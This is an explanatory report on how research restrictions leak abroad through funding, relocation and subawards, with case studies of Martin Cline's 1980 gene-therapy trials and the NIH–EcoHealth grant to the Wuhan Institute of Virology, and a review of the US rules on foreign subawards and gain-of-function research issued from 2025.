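# How research restrictions leak abroad through grants and collaborations

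## What does it mean for a research restriction to leak abroad?

A research restriction leaks when the restricted work continues or grows outside the rule's reach because of the rule. Governments restrict research by refusing to fund it, forbidding it, or requiring a licence to send the necessary equipment and knowledge abroad. Every such rule has a limit, often a national border or the terms of a grant, and scientists and companies can sometimes continue the work beyond it. Climate economists use the similar term "carbon leakage" for the extra emissions abroad when one country makes it expensive to burn coal and some of its steelmaking moves to a country that does not.

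An early case involved Martin Cline, a professor of medicine at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). In May 1979 he asked the university's committee on human subjects to approve an attempt to treat sickle cell disease by putting new genes into patients' blood-forming cells. A year later the committee had still not decided. In July 1980 Cline tried the procedure abroad on two patients with thalassemia, another inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. An Israeli committee had approved a version of the plan without recombinant DNA (genes spliced together in the laboratory, which US guidelines covered), and the head of one clinical division in Italy had given oral approval. Cline used recombinant genes in both patients and told the Israeli doctors afterwards by telephone. When he returned, he learned that the UCLA committee had rejected the proposal because it wanted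 more work in mice first.

American rules still applied to the experiments Cline did abroad. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, withheld $162,283 from another of Cline's grants, for work in mice, and the Departmental Appeals Board upheld the penalty in *UCLA School of Medicine, DAB No. 340* (1982). According to a footnote in the ruling, Cline had paid for the experiments from non-federal funds that UCLA administered, but NIH had supported their early phases. The human subjects regulations applied for a different reason. Robert Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for a US bioethics commission, explains that they covered investigators at any institution that had signed an agreement with the government, regardless of who paid or where the work took place. A scientist with no American employer or grant could have treated the same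 two patients under only Israeli and Italian rules.

### Kinds of restriction and what they attach to

A funding condition limits what public money may pay for, and the same work stays lawful with other money. The standard American example is the Dickey-Wicker amendment, a rider Congress has attached to the annual health budget since the mid-1990s. It forbids federal spending on creating human embryos for research and on research that destroys them. According to The New Atlantis' *Stem Cell Research Funding*, a 2012 history, the central federal question was never whether such research was legal, and James Thomson used private money to derive the first human embryonic stem cells in 1998. The House and Senate bills for fiscal 2026 both kept the rider, according to *FY2026 Appropriations Section by Section* (2025), a guide from the religious advocacy group ERLC.

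A legal ban makes research unlawful no matter who funds it. Florida's 2023 ban, *Florida Statutes § 381.875* (FindLaw), prohibits research that is reasonably likely to create an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, roughly a germ that could start a pandemic and that scientists have made more contagious or deadly.

An export control restricts what research needs rather than the research itself, by requiring a licence to send listed goods, software or technical knowledge to certain countries or persons. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, an October 2022 rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, required such licences for advanced computer chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China.

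Any of these rules needs something that brings an activity under it, a connecting factor. Six of them matter for research:

- Money: the Dickey-Wicker amendment applies to whatever the federal health budget pays for.
- Place: Florida prohibits the creation of enhanced pathogens "in this state".
- Person: under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*, no such person may help to develop biological weapons in any country without a licence.
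- Institution: a university that takes NIH money for gene-splicing research must follow NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules* in all its gene-splicing projects, including those that NIH does not fund.
- Item: the 2022 chip rule extended licence requirements to more foreign-made products when the customer is one of 28 listed Chinese entities.
- Market: the EU's AI Act applies to a company outside the EU that sells its AI system there.

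A connecting factor often covers less than its name suggests. Inside the United States, NIH applies its gene-splicing guidelines to the whole institution. Abroad, they cover only research that NIH funds and human tests of materials that an institution developed with NIH money and is still helping to test (NIH 2024). They don't cover a laboratory experiment that the same institution sponsors overseas with private money. Nationality is also a narrower test than it sounds. K&L Gates' *US Government Imposes Significant New Export Controls* (2022), a law firm's briefing, notes that "U.S. person" includes citizens and permanent residents wherever they work, and the foreign branches of American companies, but not a separately established foreign subsidiary. Such a subsidiary can do what its American parent may not, provided its American staff take no part.

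The market is harder to escape, since a company that moves its laboratory still wants its customers. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies the same reasoning to taxes. It warns that companies may respond to a tax on data centres by moving their computing, and gives this as a reason to tax consumption, which moves less easily. A small market gives companies less reason to comply, however, and *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, raises the worry that the UK's limited market could leave it open to "regulatory flight". Controlling market access also does nothing about work that never reaches customers in the regulated country, which includes much research.

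### Routes out

When a restriction applies through funding, the simplest way to avoid it is to find other funding, which researchers can do without moving. For most of the two decades after 1974, the US government would not fund research on in vitro fertilisation. As Cook-Deegan describes, the work continued at private centres supported by patients' fees and donations. It did not have to leave the country.

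Grant money can also cross the border. The organisation that receives a grant directly from the funder, called the prime recipient, may pass part of it to another organisation to do some of the work. This is called a subaward, which is how US money reached virus experiments in Wuhan. No subaward is needed if a foreign partner pays for the restricted step. The partner does the experiment under its own country's law, the scientist at home contributes a design or an analysis, and they publish the paper together.

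People and firms can relocate, for a summer as Cline did or for good. Materials can travel without them. In a British case from the 1990s, a woman wanted to conceive with sperm that doctors had taken from her comatose husband, who could not give the written consent that British law required. Cook-Deegan reports that the sperm was exported to another EU country to get around this. Companies can also use the threat of leaving to bargain. OpenAI has warned that "regulatory arbitrage" will drive AI development to countries with little oversight, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) treats such warnings as part of a mistaken case for dropping safety rules. The warnings are weak evidence of how many firms would leave, because they come from the firms that the rules would bind.

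A laboratory that may not derive an embryonic stem cell line, a self-renewing culture of cells from a human embryo, can also obtain one from colleagues abroad. The list of lines eligible for US funding under the 2001 stem cell policy included lines from several parts of the world. The home government has some control over these imports because it can set terms on what it accepts. In 2009, for example, NIH required lines from other countries to meet the same standards of donor consent as American ones.

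Computing can move abroad with little or no physical movement, because developers can use chips over a network, usually by renting them. Chinese AI developers have used chips this way that they were not allowed to buy. *Beyond Training* (2026), which examines rules on running finished AI models, concludes that a national regulator has broad powers over users and suppliers inside its territory but none outside it, so a determined actor can relocate the computing rather than comply.

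Most leakage is not cheating. Cline's experiments were evasion, because the rules applied to him and he broke them. The private fertility centres were a case of lawful displacement, which Congress had expected. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) uses the word "avoision" for conduct between the two, which complies with the letter of a rule, runs against its intent, and benefits whoever does it. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, for instance, seed producers used radiation and mutagenic chemicals to make crops with similar qualities that fell outside the legal definition. The director of NIH drew the same distinction in 1980, when he asked the committee investigating Cline whether Cline had violated the spirit of the rules. The committee had already found specific violations and did not take up the question.

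Work is not leakage if the restriction never covered it and did not cause it. For example, a foreign team might plan an experiment for years with its own government's money, then publish the paper a month after an American ban begins. Someone counting papers could mistake this for leakage because of the timing.

### The leakage rate

The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), a survey of research by the UN's climate panel, defines carbon leakage as the increase in emissions outside the countries that act, divided by the reduction in the emissions of those countries. An International Energy Agency definition, which CEESE's *Carbon leakage* quotes, specifies that both changes must be a result of the policy. For research the measure becomes

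leakage rate = (rise in activity elsewhere caused by the rule) ÷ (fall in activity where the rule applies).

Suppose a country restricts a type of experiment, and the number of projects there falls from 100 to 60. Because of the rule, projects abroad rise by 20. The leakage rate is 20 ÷ 40, or 50%, and the world total falls by 20, half of what the home figures suggest. In general, a cut of *R* at home with a leakage rate of *L* lowers the world total by *R* × (1 − *L*). With the same cut of 40 at home, other responses abroad give these results:

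| Change in projects abroad because of the rule | Leakage rate | Change in world total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | −40 |
| +20 | 50% | −20 |
| +40 | 100% | 0 |
| +50 | 125% | +10 |
| −10 | −25% | −50 |

Climate economists' models have produced leakage rates both above 100% and below zero. A rate above 100% means that a policy raises emissions worldwide. One study in the IPCC's survey gives rates between 25% and 130%, depending on its assumptions, but the IPCC doubted that rates above 100% would occur in practice, because governments tend to exempt the industries most likely to move. Negative rates arise when other countries take up the cleaner technology that a policy encourages. Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, collected 25 modelling studies whose estimates run from −8% to 90%, with a mean of 27%. In research, leakage would be negative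 if foreign funders or scientists copied a restriction.

The hard part of measuring leakage is working out which changes the rule caused. Suppose that after a restriction, 40 projects are lost at home and projects abroad grow from 50 to 80. Counting all 30 new projects as leakage gives a rate of 75%. But if rising foreign budgets would have brought the number abroad to 60 anyway, only 20 are leakage and the rate is 50%. If 10 of the 40 projects lost at home were also about to end anyway, the rule cut only 30, and the rate is 20 out of 30, or 67%. Researchers can't observe what would have happened without the rule, so they have to estimate it, usually from fields or countries that the rule did not affect.

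Economists still disagree about how much carbon leakage occurs, even though they have prices, tonnages and customs records, far more data than anyone has on laboratory projects. IISD's *Addressing Carbon Leakage* cites two averages from historical data, 25% from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and 13% from the OECD. *Revisiting Carbon Leakage*, an IMF working paper by Misch and Wingender (2021), describes the rate as still subject to significant uncertainty. Chen and colleagues explain that a model can isolate a policy's effect only by making strong assumptions, while observed data mix that effect with those of recessions, energy prices and other policies. When they pooled the observational studies, they found no statistically significant effect of emissions trading on international trade but a clear one on where firms invest. Most of those studies cover years when European regulators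 gave vulnerable industries generous free permits, so the trade result reflects a rule that was lenient toward the firms most likely to leave.

In the models, leakage depends heavily on how much of the world's emissions a scheme covers. Across the studies that Chen and colleagues reviewed, the leakage rate was nearly five points lower for every additional ten percentage points of world emissions covered. In one model, leakage through lost competitiveness fell from 28% to 3% if China joined the EU's effort.

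Unlike the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide, the danger of an experiment depends on who does it and where. If the 20 displaced projects in the earlier example go to laboratories where an accident is three times as likely, and each original project counts as one unit of risk, the home country's risk falls by 40 units while the rest of the world's rises by 60. Leakage is then 50% by number of projects but 150% by risk, so the rule has made the world more dangerous while reducing the amount of research.

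### When leakage is failure

How much a leak matters depends on the purpose of the rule. When President George W. Bush limited federal funding of stem cell research in 2001 to cell lines that already existed, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2001) explained that taxpayers' money should not "sanction or encourage" the destruction of more embryos. Bush's memoir recalls the bioethicist Leon Kass saying that, by funding only existing lines, "you are not complicit in their destruction". Such a rule is meant to keep citizens' money from supporting an act, so it still achieves its purpose if a foreign laboratory derives a new line with its own funds. In Cook-Deegan's account, legislators imposed the embryo research bans knowing that the same research would continue privately.

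Complicity is a hard test to apply, however. CBHD's *Federally Funding Embryonic Stem Cell Research* recounts that people who shared Bush's view of the embryo disagreed over whether paying for work on cells from destroyed embryos was itself a kind of participation. On the stricter view, public money going to the forbidden act and materials coming back from it matter, but the number of foreign experiments does not.

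A rule against a worldwide hazard has no such defence. An epidemic that starts in a foreign laboratory can reach the country that banned the experiment, so the rule has to reduce the total risk worldwide. How much leakage is tolerable depends on how the hazard works. If each experiment adds a small chance of an accident, the rule keeps half its benefit when half the experiments it blocks are done abroad just as safely. If the danger is a single success whose method is then published, the rule may do little more than delay it, even with only 5% leakage. Cook-Deegan applied this reasoning to human cloning in the 1990s, arguing that a moratorium on federal funding would be "useless" if the aim was to stop all cloning and the main worry was "an egocentric billionaire".

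Export controls need a different measure because they usually aim to deny a capability to a particular country. They can still work if the world total stays constant or grows, so leakage should be measured by how much the target country obtains by other routes.

Even a rule that only aims to keep public money out of research takes away a means of controlling it. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the moratorium on funding for in vitro fertilisation research had removed the federal government's most direct line of authority for influencing embryo research and infertility treatment. Cook-Deegan went further, arguing that because the government had declined to pay for the work, it could not control or even monitor it.

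## How did US grant money reach virus experiments in Wuhan?

US money reached virus experiments in Wuhan through a subaward. NIH gave a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit that studies how diseases pass from wildlife to people, and EcoHealth paid the Wuhan Institute of Virology, a Chinese state laboratory, to do part of the research. Less than five months after the project began, the White House paused federal funding for experiments that might make certain viruses more dangerous. NIH decided that the pause did not cover the work in Wuhan and let it continue, on condition that EcoHealth report any worrying result. NIH later concluded that EcoHealth had failed to do so, but never obtained the laboratory records that might have settled the matter.

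The main account of what went wrong is *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023), an audit by the Office of Inspector General of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department. Its findings show three weaknesses. NIH staff relied largely on what EcoHealth told them when deciding whether the work fell under the pause. NIH then depended on EcoHealth to report its own results. When NIH wanted to check those results, it had no direct relationship with the laboratory that produced them.

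The case does not settle the origin of COVID-19. NIH's analysis found that the viruses studied under the grant were too distantly related to the virus that causes COVID-19 to have been its source. At the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic's hearing *Overseeing the Overseers* (2024), NIH's principal deputy director, Lawrence Tabak, said that the origin was still not certain.

### The grant and the subawards

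The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH that funds research on infections, awarded the grant on May 27, 2014. The grant funded research on the risk that bat coronaviruses in China would spread to people, as the SARS virus had in 2002. By 2020 NIAID had awarded $3,748,715 under it.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reported in *Federal Research* (2023) that EcoHealth paid the institute in Wuhan $598,611 between June 2014 and May 2019, about 16% of the grant. EcoHealth paid another $201,221 to Wuhan University, which collected samples and ran questionnaires among people exposed to bats. The institute analysed bat samples and did genetic experiments on coronaviruses, and those experiments raised the question of whether the pause applied.

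The institute also received a larger sum of US money by a longer route. The US Agency for International Development funded the University of California, Davis, which funded EcoHealth, which paid the institute $815,109 for work on detecting viruses. Federal rules require a grant recipient to report the subawards it makes, but not the subawards its partners make in turn. GAO learned of this money by interviewing EcoHealth. No federal agency funded the institute directly from 2014 to 2021, the years GAO examined.

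EcoHealth did not report the NIH subawards either. The law required it to enter every subaward of $25,000 or more in a public database, but it entered none for more than five years, until July 2020, when NIH made reporting a condition for lifting a suspension. The HHS Office of Inspector General thought that NIH should have noticed as early as 2016, when NIH renewed the grant for a third year. EcoHealth's yearly financial statements also left out the proper subaward totals from 2016 to 2019, which EcoHealth said was on its accountants' advice. Until 2020, anyone searching the federal spending database could find EcoHealth's grant but not the payments to Wuhan. NIH knew where the work was going, because its May 2014 award notice listed the institute as a participant.

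The institute was part of the project before the pause began, so the pause cannot have driven the work to China, and the case is not displacement in the strict sense. The pause was a condition on federal funding and applied wherever a grantee spent the money, so it formally covered work in Wuhan. The case shows that such a rule can still have little control over work abroad.

### Who decided that the pause did not apply

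On October 17, 2014, the White House announced a pause in new federal funding for gain-of-function projects that "may be reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful in mammals or more transmissible between them through the air passages. (MERS, or Middle East respiratory syndrome, is another severe disease caused by a coronavirus.) The pause did not cover the study of natural viruses unless researchers could expect a test to make them more harmful or transmissible in these ways. The government also asked privately funded scientists to stop such work voluntarily.

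NIAID did not write to EcoHealth about the matter until May 28, 2016, nineteen months later. Its staff had read the project's second annual progress report, filed two weeks earlier, and thought some of the work might be gain-of-function research. They gave EcoHealth 15 days to say whether it was. EcoHealth replied on June 8 that the aim was to understand where the MERS virus came from, and that the work was highly unlikely to produce anything more dangerous. It offered to stop experiments at once with any altered virus that grew faster than a set benchmark or more efficiently in human airway cells. It would also tell NIAID and help decide what to do next.

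On July 7 NIAID ruled that the pause did not apply. GAO reports two scientific reasons for the ruling: the genetic material came from distantly related bat viruses, and published work had found similar altered viruses to be less harmful. GAO also reports a simpler argument, that NIAID had made the grant before the pause began. That argument is hard to reconcile with NIAID's warning in a May letter that the pause would apply to any gain-of-function work under the grant.

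The scientific reasons may have been good, but the way NIAID reached the decision was weak. Applying the definition requires a prediction, and much of the information behind NIAID's prediction came from the organisation that wanted to do the experiments. NIAID's staff put the grant on the agenda of their weekly meeting on gain-of-function research, but the HHS Office of Inspector General records no review by anyone outside the agency.

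In December 2017 HHS replaced the pause with a review framework that kept this feature, called Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO), and NIH began funding such work again. The framework covers research that reviewers can reasonably expect to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, the kind of altered germ that Florida's 2023 ban also covers. A multidisciplinary HHS panel weighs the risks and benefits of such research before it is funded, but the panel reviews only what the funding agency refers to it.

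NIAID's written procedure told staff to "err on the side of inclusion" when unsure whether to send a proposal to its internal review committee, which could refer it to HHS. In 2018 NIAID reviewed the EcoHealth grant again and decided the new framework did not apply. It referred none of EcoHealth's three NIH grants to HHS. On April 30, 2020, a week after NIH terminated the grant that funded the Wuhan work, NIAID staff noticed a possible reference to enhanced pathogens in the application for one of the other two, which was for research in Southeast Asia. They sent questions on May 1, received answers on May 5, and concluded on May 7 that no further action was necessary, though they noted this might change and added a stop-and-notify condition. They did not send the application to the internal committee.

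Whether the Wuhan work was gain-of-function research is still in dispute. The auditors declined to judge, calling it "a scientific issue beyond our scope and expertise". They recommended that NIH check whether staff were in fact erring on the side of inclusion, and NIH agreed. NIH told Congress in October 2021 that the research did not meet the definition of work on enhanced pathogens, because nobody had shown that the viruses could infect humans. But Republican staff of the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic concluded in *An Evaluation of the Evidence Surrounding EcoHealth Alliance, Inc.'s Research Activities* (2024) that EcoHealth had used taxpayers' money to "facilitate gain-of-function research" in Wuhan.

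These conclusions conflict less than they seem to. Gain-of-function research ordinarily includes any experiment meant to make a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible, but the 2017 framework covers only pathogens that could cause a pandemic in humans. An experiment can therefore be gain-of-function research without falling under the framework. The results of the experiments also cannot settle whether NIAID decided correctly in 2016, because whether the pause applied depended on what reviewers could reasonably have expected beforehand.

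### A benchmark in place of a ban

If NIAID had decided that the pause applied, it would have had to withhold money for the experiments. Instead it accepted a version of EcoHealth's offer, with a benchmark of more than one log, or tenfold, growth. NIAID left out the other trigger EcoHealth had proposed, growth in human airway cells.

The wording then changed almost every year. HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum*, the January 2025 decision that barred EcoHealth from federal funding, sets out the history:

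| Grant year | Benchmark in the award notice | EcoHealth's duty if a virus exceeded it |
|---|---|---|
| Year 3 (2016–17) | Growth more than 1 log above the parent strain | Stop all experiments with the virus and send the data to NIAID and the Wuhan institute's biosafety committee |
| Year 4 (2017–18) | None, because NIAID left out the condition by mistake | None stated |
| Year 5 (2018–19) | Growth more than 1 log above wild-type (natural) strains | Notify NIAID immediately; further work might need HHS review |
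| Renewal (from July 2019) | None, because NIAID judged the new work to be outside the 2017 framework | None stated |

The Year 5 version of the condition no longer required EcoHealth to stop. HHS maintains that the condition bound EcoHealth throughout Years 3 to 5, including the year it was missing from the notice.

Unlike a ban, which applies before an experiment, the benchmark applied only once a faster-growing virus already existed. It depended on somebody in Wuhan measuring the growth correctly, EcoHealth recognising what the measurement meant, and NIAID hearing about it in time to act. The condition did not say how to measure growth. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General, NIH also never defined what "immediately" meant or how EcoHealth should give notice. The auditors recommended that NIH define both, and NIH agreed.

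### The report that arrived two years late

Year 5 of the grant ended in May 2019, and EcoHealth's progress report for that year was due by the end of September. NIAID renewed the grant for another five years on July 24 without waiting for the report. According to NIH's computer logs, Peter Daszak, EcoHealth's president and the lead scientist on the grant, opened a draft of the report in NIH's online system that same day. He did not pass it to the colleague who had authority to submit it.

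HHS policy required NIH to follow up on a late report within 30 days of the deadline. NIH first asked for EcoHealth's report on July 23, 2021, nearly 22 months after it was due, and EcoHealth filed it on August 3. NIH's reviewers concluded that one of the Wuhan experiments had produced a virus that exceeded the benchmark. EcoHealth had not sent a separate notice of that result.

EcoHealth disputes both the lateness and the result. It says that its staff uploaded the report in July 2019, but that NIH's system locked them out because the renewal had already gone through. It also says that NIH did not return its calls, kept funding the project and never asked for the report, so staff thought they had complied. The auditors found that EcoHealth had contacted NIH about the report in late July 2019, but found no sign that it had mentioned a technical problem. NIH's own investigation found no lockout.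 According to the subcommittee's final report, as summarised by HHS, EcoHealth used the system on 72 days between July 2019 and July 2021 and could have submitted the report on any of them. The subcommittee also quoted an October 2021 email in which Daszak wrote, "when it was re-funded, we assumed we didn't need to". The Democratic members, who disagreed with the Republicans about much else, also found the lockout story inconsistent with the documents. The evidence on the lockout is against EcoHealth, although nobody disputes that NIH failed to ask for the report.

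It is less clear whether EcoHealth had already reported the result. EcoHealth says it had described the same experiment in its Year 4 report, which it filed in April 2018 and Daszak also emailed to the NIAID official in charge of the grant. NIH's experts thought it more likely than not that the two reports described different experiments. GAO compared the reports and could not tell whether the experiments were the same.

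EcoHealth also denies that the virus grew as much as NIH believed. Its representatives told GAO that the experiment was small, that the difference was not statistically significant, and that the Wuhan researchers had used a measure that counts inactive virus along with active virus. They accepted that the institute should have used a better measure. GAO pointed out that the progress report did not mention statistical significance. HHS wrote in 2025 only that the experiment had "possibly" exceeded the benchmark, and the Democratic members of the subcommittee wrote that the results "arguably" did. The auditors again took no position on the science, but they agreed with NIH that mentioning a result in an annual report is not immediate notification.

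Whichever account is right, nobody at NIH acted on the result until August 2021. If NIH is right about the experiments, it learned of the result at least two years late because EcoHealth did not report it. If EcoHealth is right, NIAID had the result in April 2018 and did not react, and the experiment took place in the year when the award notice lacked the condition. Self-reporting failed in either case, because it requires the grantee to report and the funder to read the reports. At the hearing with Tabak in May 2024, Brad Wenstrup, the subcommittee's Republican chairman, blamed a system in which "it is up to the grantee to oversee themselves".

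### The laboratory records

To try to settle the argument, NIH told EcoHealth on November 5, 2021, to provide the Wuhan institute's laboratory notebooks and electronic files for the experiments in the Year 4 and Year 5 reports. EcoHealth answered that it had no copies and had forwarded the letter to Wuhan. NIH asked again in January 2022, and EcoHealth forwarded that letter too, but NIH never received the records.

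NIH could not demand them directly from the institute. As GAO explains, a federal agency has a direct relationship with the organisation that receives its grant but none with that organisation's subrecipients. Federal regulations make the prime recipient responsible for monitoring subrecipients. NIH therefore had legal rights against EcoHealth, which had contractual rights against the institute.

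The HHS Office of Inspector General found that EcoHealth's staff met the institute's scientists in person at least 20 times between June 2014 and December 2019 and travelled to Wuhan at least once a year. The institute cooperated with EcoHealth's monitoring for several years but stopped after the COVID-19 outbreak, when China was resisting international enquiries more generally. The auditors warned that in some countries politics may leave a prime recipient with little ability to monitor its partner, whatever the contract says.

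It is unclear whether this contract gave EcoHealth the right to see the Wuhan institute's records. The auditors reported that EcoHealth's subaward agreements allowed it to examine and audit its partners' records. But NIH reviewed the Wuhan agreement in 2022 and decided that it lacked the access clause that federal rules require, according to HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum* of May 2024, which opened the case against EcoHealth. A proper clause would have given EcoHealth a stronger legal claim, but someone would still have had to enforce it against a state laboratory in China.

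Daszak himself did little to get the notebooks. He testified that the grant did not require him to hold or produce the institute's notebooks. To support his claim that the two experiments were the same, he called Shi Zhengli, the senior scientist at the institute, who assured him that they were. Staff from both parties on the House subcommittee noted that he had passed on NIH's requests but never asked for the notebooks himself.

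EcoHealth's argument about timing is stronger. In April 2020, 18 months before asking for the notebooks, NIH had ordered EcoHealth to stop paying the institute. By the time NIH asked, EcoHealth had no money to withhold and no further work to offer, so the institute had little reason to comply. NIH's one other channel was diplomacy, but officials told GAO that they had not asked the State Department for help because they had no formal process for doing so.

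The auditors could trace the spending much further than the research, because the financial records passed through New York while the laboratory notebooks stayed in Wuhan. They checked 150 payments worth about $2.6 million and disallowed $89,171. The disallowed costs included a $5 alcoholic drink on a hotel bill, a duplicate charge from the Wuhan institute for laboratory studies, and overheads that the institute billed at 11%, above the 8% limit for foreign partners.

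The Inspector General recommended closer monitoring of grants with foreign subrecipients. NIH replied that it might need new authority to do this, and GAO urged it to use its existing powers in the meantime, such as special award conditions and stricter vetting. The government has since changed its rules on foreign subawards and risky biological research.

### Suspension and debarment

NIH first tried to end the arrangement in April 2020. On April 19, it told EcoHealth to stop paying the institute while it reviewed allegations that the pandemic virus had come from there. Five days later it terminated the whole grant "for convenience". The HHS Office of Inspector General found that the regulations did not allow termination on that ground, and that NIH had not told EcoHealth of its right to appeal. EcoHealth appealed anyway, and in July NIH reinstated the grant but suspended it in the same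 letter. To lift the suspension, EcoHealth would have had to arrange an outside inspection of the Wuhan laboratory and supply a sample of the pandemic virus that the institute had used to sequence it. EcoHealth called some of the terms "effectively impossible".

The suspension lasted almost three years. In August 2022 NIH permanently ended the subaward to the institute, and in April 2023 it resumed the rest of the grant under tighter conditions. According to the Republican staff of the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic, Daszak did not tell NIAID during the negotiations that the institute still held unanalysed samples and genetic sequences that US money had paid for.

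HHS then turned to debarment, which excludes an organisation from grants and contracts across the federal government. It suspended the institute in July 2023, received no reply, and debarred it for ten years that September. It suspended EcoHealth on May 15, 2024, and in January 2025 debarred it until May 14, 2029, five years from the start of the suspension. Debarments do not usually exceed three years. EcoHealth had dismissed Daszak a few days before the decision. It had also offered to accept an independent monitor and give up all research on recombinant (gene-spliced) viruses. The deciding official at HHS wrote that these changes "came too late" to be believable.

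The decision on EcoHealth was based on its conduct as a grantee: it submitted the report late, did not send the notification, did not make a serious effort to obtain the records, and gave explanations that the evidence contradicted. The official made no finding that the experiments were gain-of-function research.

Debarment also affects where such work happens, but the effect varies. The University of California, Irvine, had a separate NIH grant with a subaward to the same institute for work on the nervous system. On NIH's orders, it suspended the subaward in May 2020, paid the institute nothing, even for work already done, and moved the work to the United States by assigning it to one of its own researchers. But debarment removes only American money. If the institute continues its coronavirus research with Chinese funds, the US government will have no benchmark to enforce and no annual reports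 due.

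## What do the new US rules on foreign subawards and risky biology change?

Rules that the US government has issued since May 2025 would block a repeat of the Wuhan subaward. NIH no longer lets grantees pass money to foreign laboratories, and a separate July 2026 policy forbids federal funding of any life sciences research in a "country of concern", with China given by the White House as an example. The new rules do less to address the reasons NIH lost track of the Wuhan experiments. Researchers still make the first judgement of whether their own work is too dangerous to fund, and NIH still relies on them to report what happens. The rules also leave privately funded work lawful.

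### Separate awards in place of subawards

On May 1, 2025, NIH stopped issuing awards that included a subaward to a foreign organisation. NIH (2025) explained that some grantees had not reported their subawards accurately, although they had to declare every one of $30,000 or more, and that it wanted to track "each dollar spent". This applied to new grants, renewals and the yearly continuations of existing grants. Grantees could still pay foreign consultants and buy specialised equipment abroad, and NIH continued to make grants directly to foreign institutions.

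In September 2025, NIH (2025) set out the replacement, a grant type coded PF5. An American institution leads the application, which has a separate component for each foreign partner that would receive money. Reviewers score the project as a whole and also consider whether each foreign component offers talent, resources, populations or conditions that the United States lacks or that would usefully add to its own. If NIH funds the project, the American institution receives the PF5 award and each foreign partner receives its own linked grant, coded RF2. NIH may fund some components and refuse others.

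| | Foreign subaward | Linked awards |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets NIH's money for the foreign work | The US grantee, which pays the foreign laboratory | The foreign organisation, under its own grant number |
| Who answers to NIH for the foreign work | The US grantee | The foreign organisation |
| Who files the financial report | The US grantee, for everything | Each organisation, for its own award |
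| Who reports scientific progress | The US grantee | The partners together |

Linked awards would have prevented one failure in the Wuhan case. EcoHealth did not report its payments to the institute for years, but if the institute had held its own grant, NIH would have recorded the payments itself.

NIH's rule applies only to NIH grants, so it would not have covered the larger sum that reached the institute from the US Agency for International Development through two American organisations. However, NIH has also tightened its rules on domestic subawards. Since June 1, 2026, NIH's *Prior Approval Requirement for Changes to Domestic Subawards* (2026) has required grantees to get permission to add a domestic subaward that was not in the application reviewers approved. NIH had not required this before, and it explained that it needs to know about every subaward to check that grantees report them.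 The notice does not require the new domestic partner to tell NIH about its own payments to others. In May 2025, NIH had announced a bigger step, extending the linked structure to domestic subawards, but gave no date.

### Would a direct grant have produced the notebooks?

NIH had no direct claim on the Wuhan institute when it wanted the institute's laboratory notebooks. NIH's *Submitting Applications with International Collaborations* (2026) lists "direct, legal relationships" with each foreign collaborator as the first benefit of the new grant structure. With a linked grant, NIH could have asked the institute for the notebooks and stopped its payments if the institute refused.

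The institute might still have refused, since it did not reply when HHS suspended it in 2023. A legal right against a Chinese state laboratory is of little use unless the laboratory wants more American money. The direct relationship should be more useful in countries where politics interferes less.

The new structure also gives NIH more monitoring to do. Under the old one, the American grantee had to monitor its foreign partner, and EcoHealth's staff at least visited Wuhan. Now each foreign organisation answers to NIH for its own award, and NIH was slow to follow up even on EcoHealth's missing report.

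The main improvement is in tracking money, but the hardest problem in Wuhan was checking the experiments. The partners continue to report scientific progress jointly, and in September 2025 NIH was still working out how they should write the report.

### The gap before the new grants

NIH had expected to have the new structure in place by September 30, 2025. On September 25, the research office of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), warned that NIH had no open call to which UCSF scientists could submit a project with a funded foreign partner (*NOT-OD-25-155 New Application Structure for NIH-Funded International Collaborations*, 2025). NIH published the call on January 20, 2026 (Seger, *NIH Publishes New Funding Opportunity for Collaborative International Research Projects*, 2026). The first applications were due on May 26 (Harvard, *Announcing New NIH International Collaborative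 Project Resources*, 2026), almost 13 months after foreign subawards ended, and they still had to go through peer review. Many of NIH's specialised programmes could use the new forms only for deadlines from September 25, 2026.

NIH's May 2025 notice affected most existing projects when their next instalment came due. NIH promised not to revise ongoing awards retroactively, but it would not issue yearly continuations that included a foreign subaward. It offered to let grantees move the foreign work to the United States where possible. If a project could not continue without its foreign partner, NIH would negotiate an agreed end to the grant, taking account of patients' safety and animals' welfare.

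Research on patients was the hardest case, because a trial cannot easily move people from one country to another. Eleven weeks after the stop, NIH (2025) allowed a temporary arrangement for studies with human subjects at foreign sites. NIH could take each foreign organisation's share out of the main grant and pay it as a separate supplement until the current grant period ended. Laboratory and animal studies did not get this option. NIH's notices do not give the number of trials or projects that lost money or time, so the length of the gap is better documented than its effect on research.

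These rules apply to dangerous and safe research alike, because NIH wanted to see where its money went. The same stop would have applied to a malaria trial with a foreign hospital and to an experiment on bat coronaviruses. A separate set of rules covers dangerous research.

### What the government will no longer fund

Four days after NIH's notice, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025). It directed agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" by foreign entities in countries of concern and in other countries without adequate oversight. It also suspended such research in the United States until the government had a new policy. An accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), presented the order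 as a response to the work of EcoHealth and the Wuhan institute.

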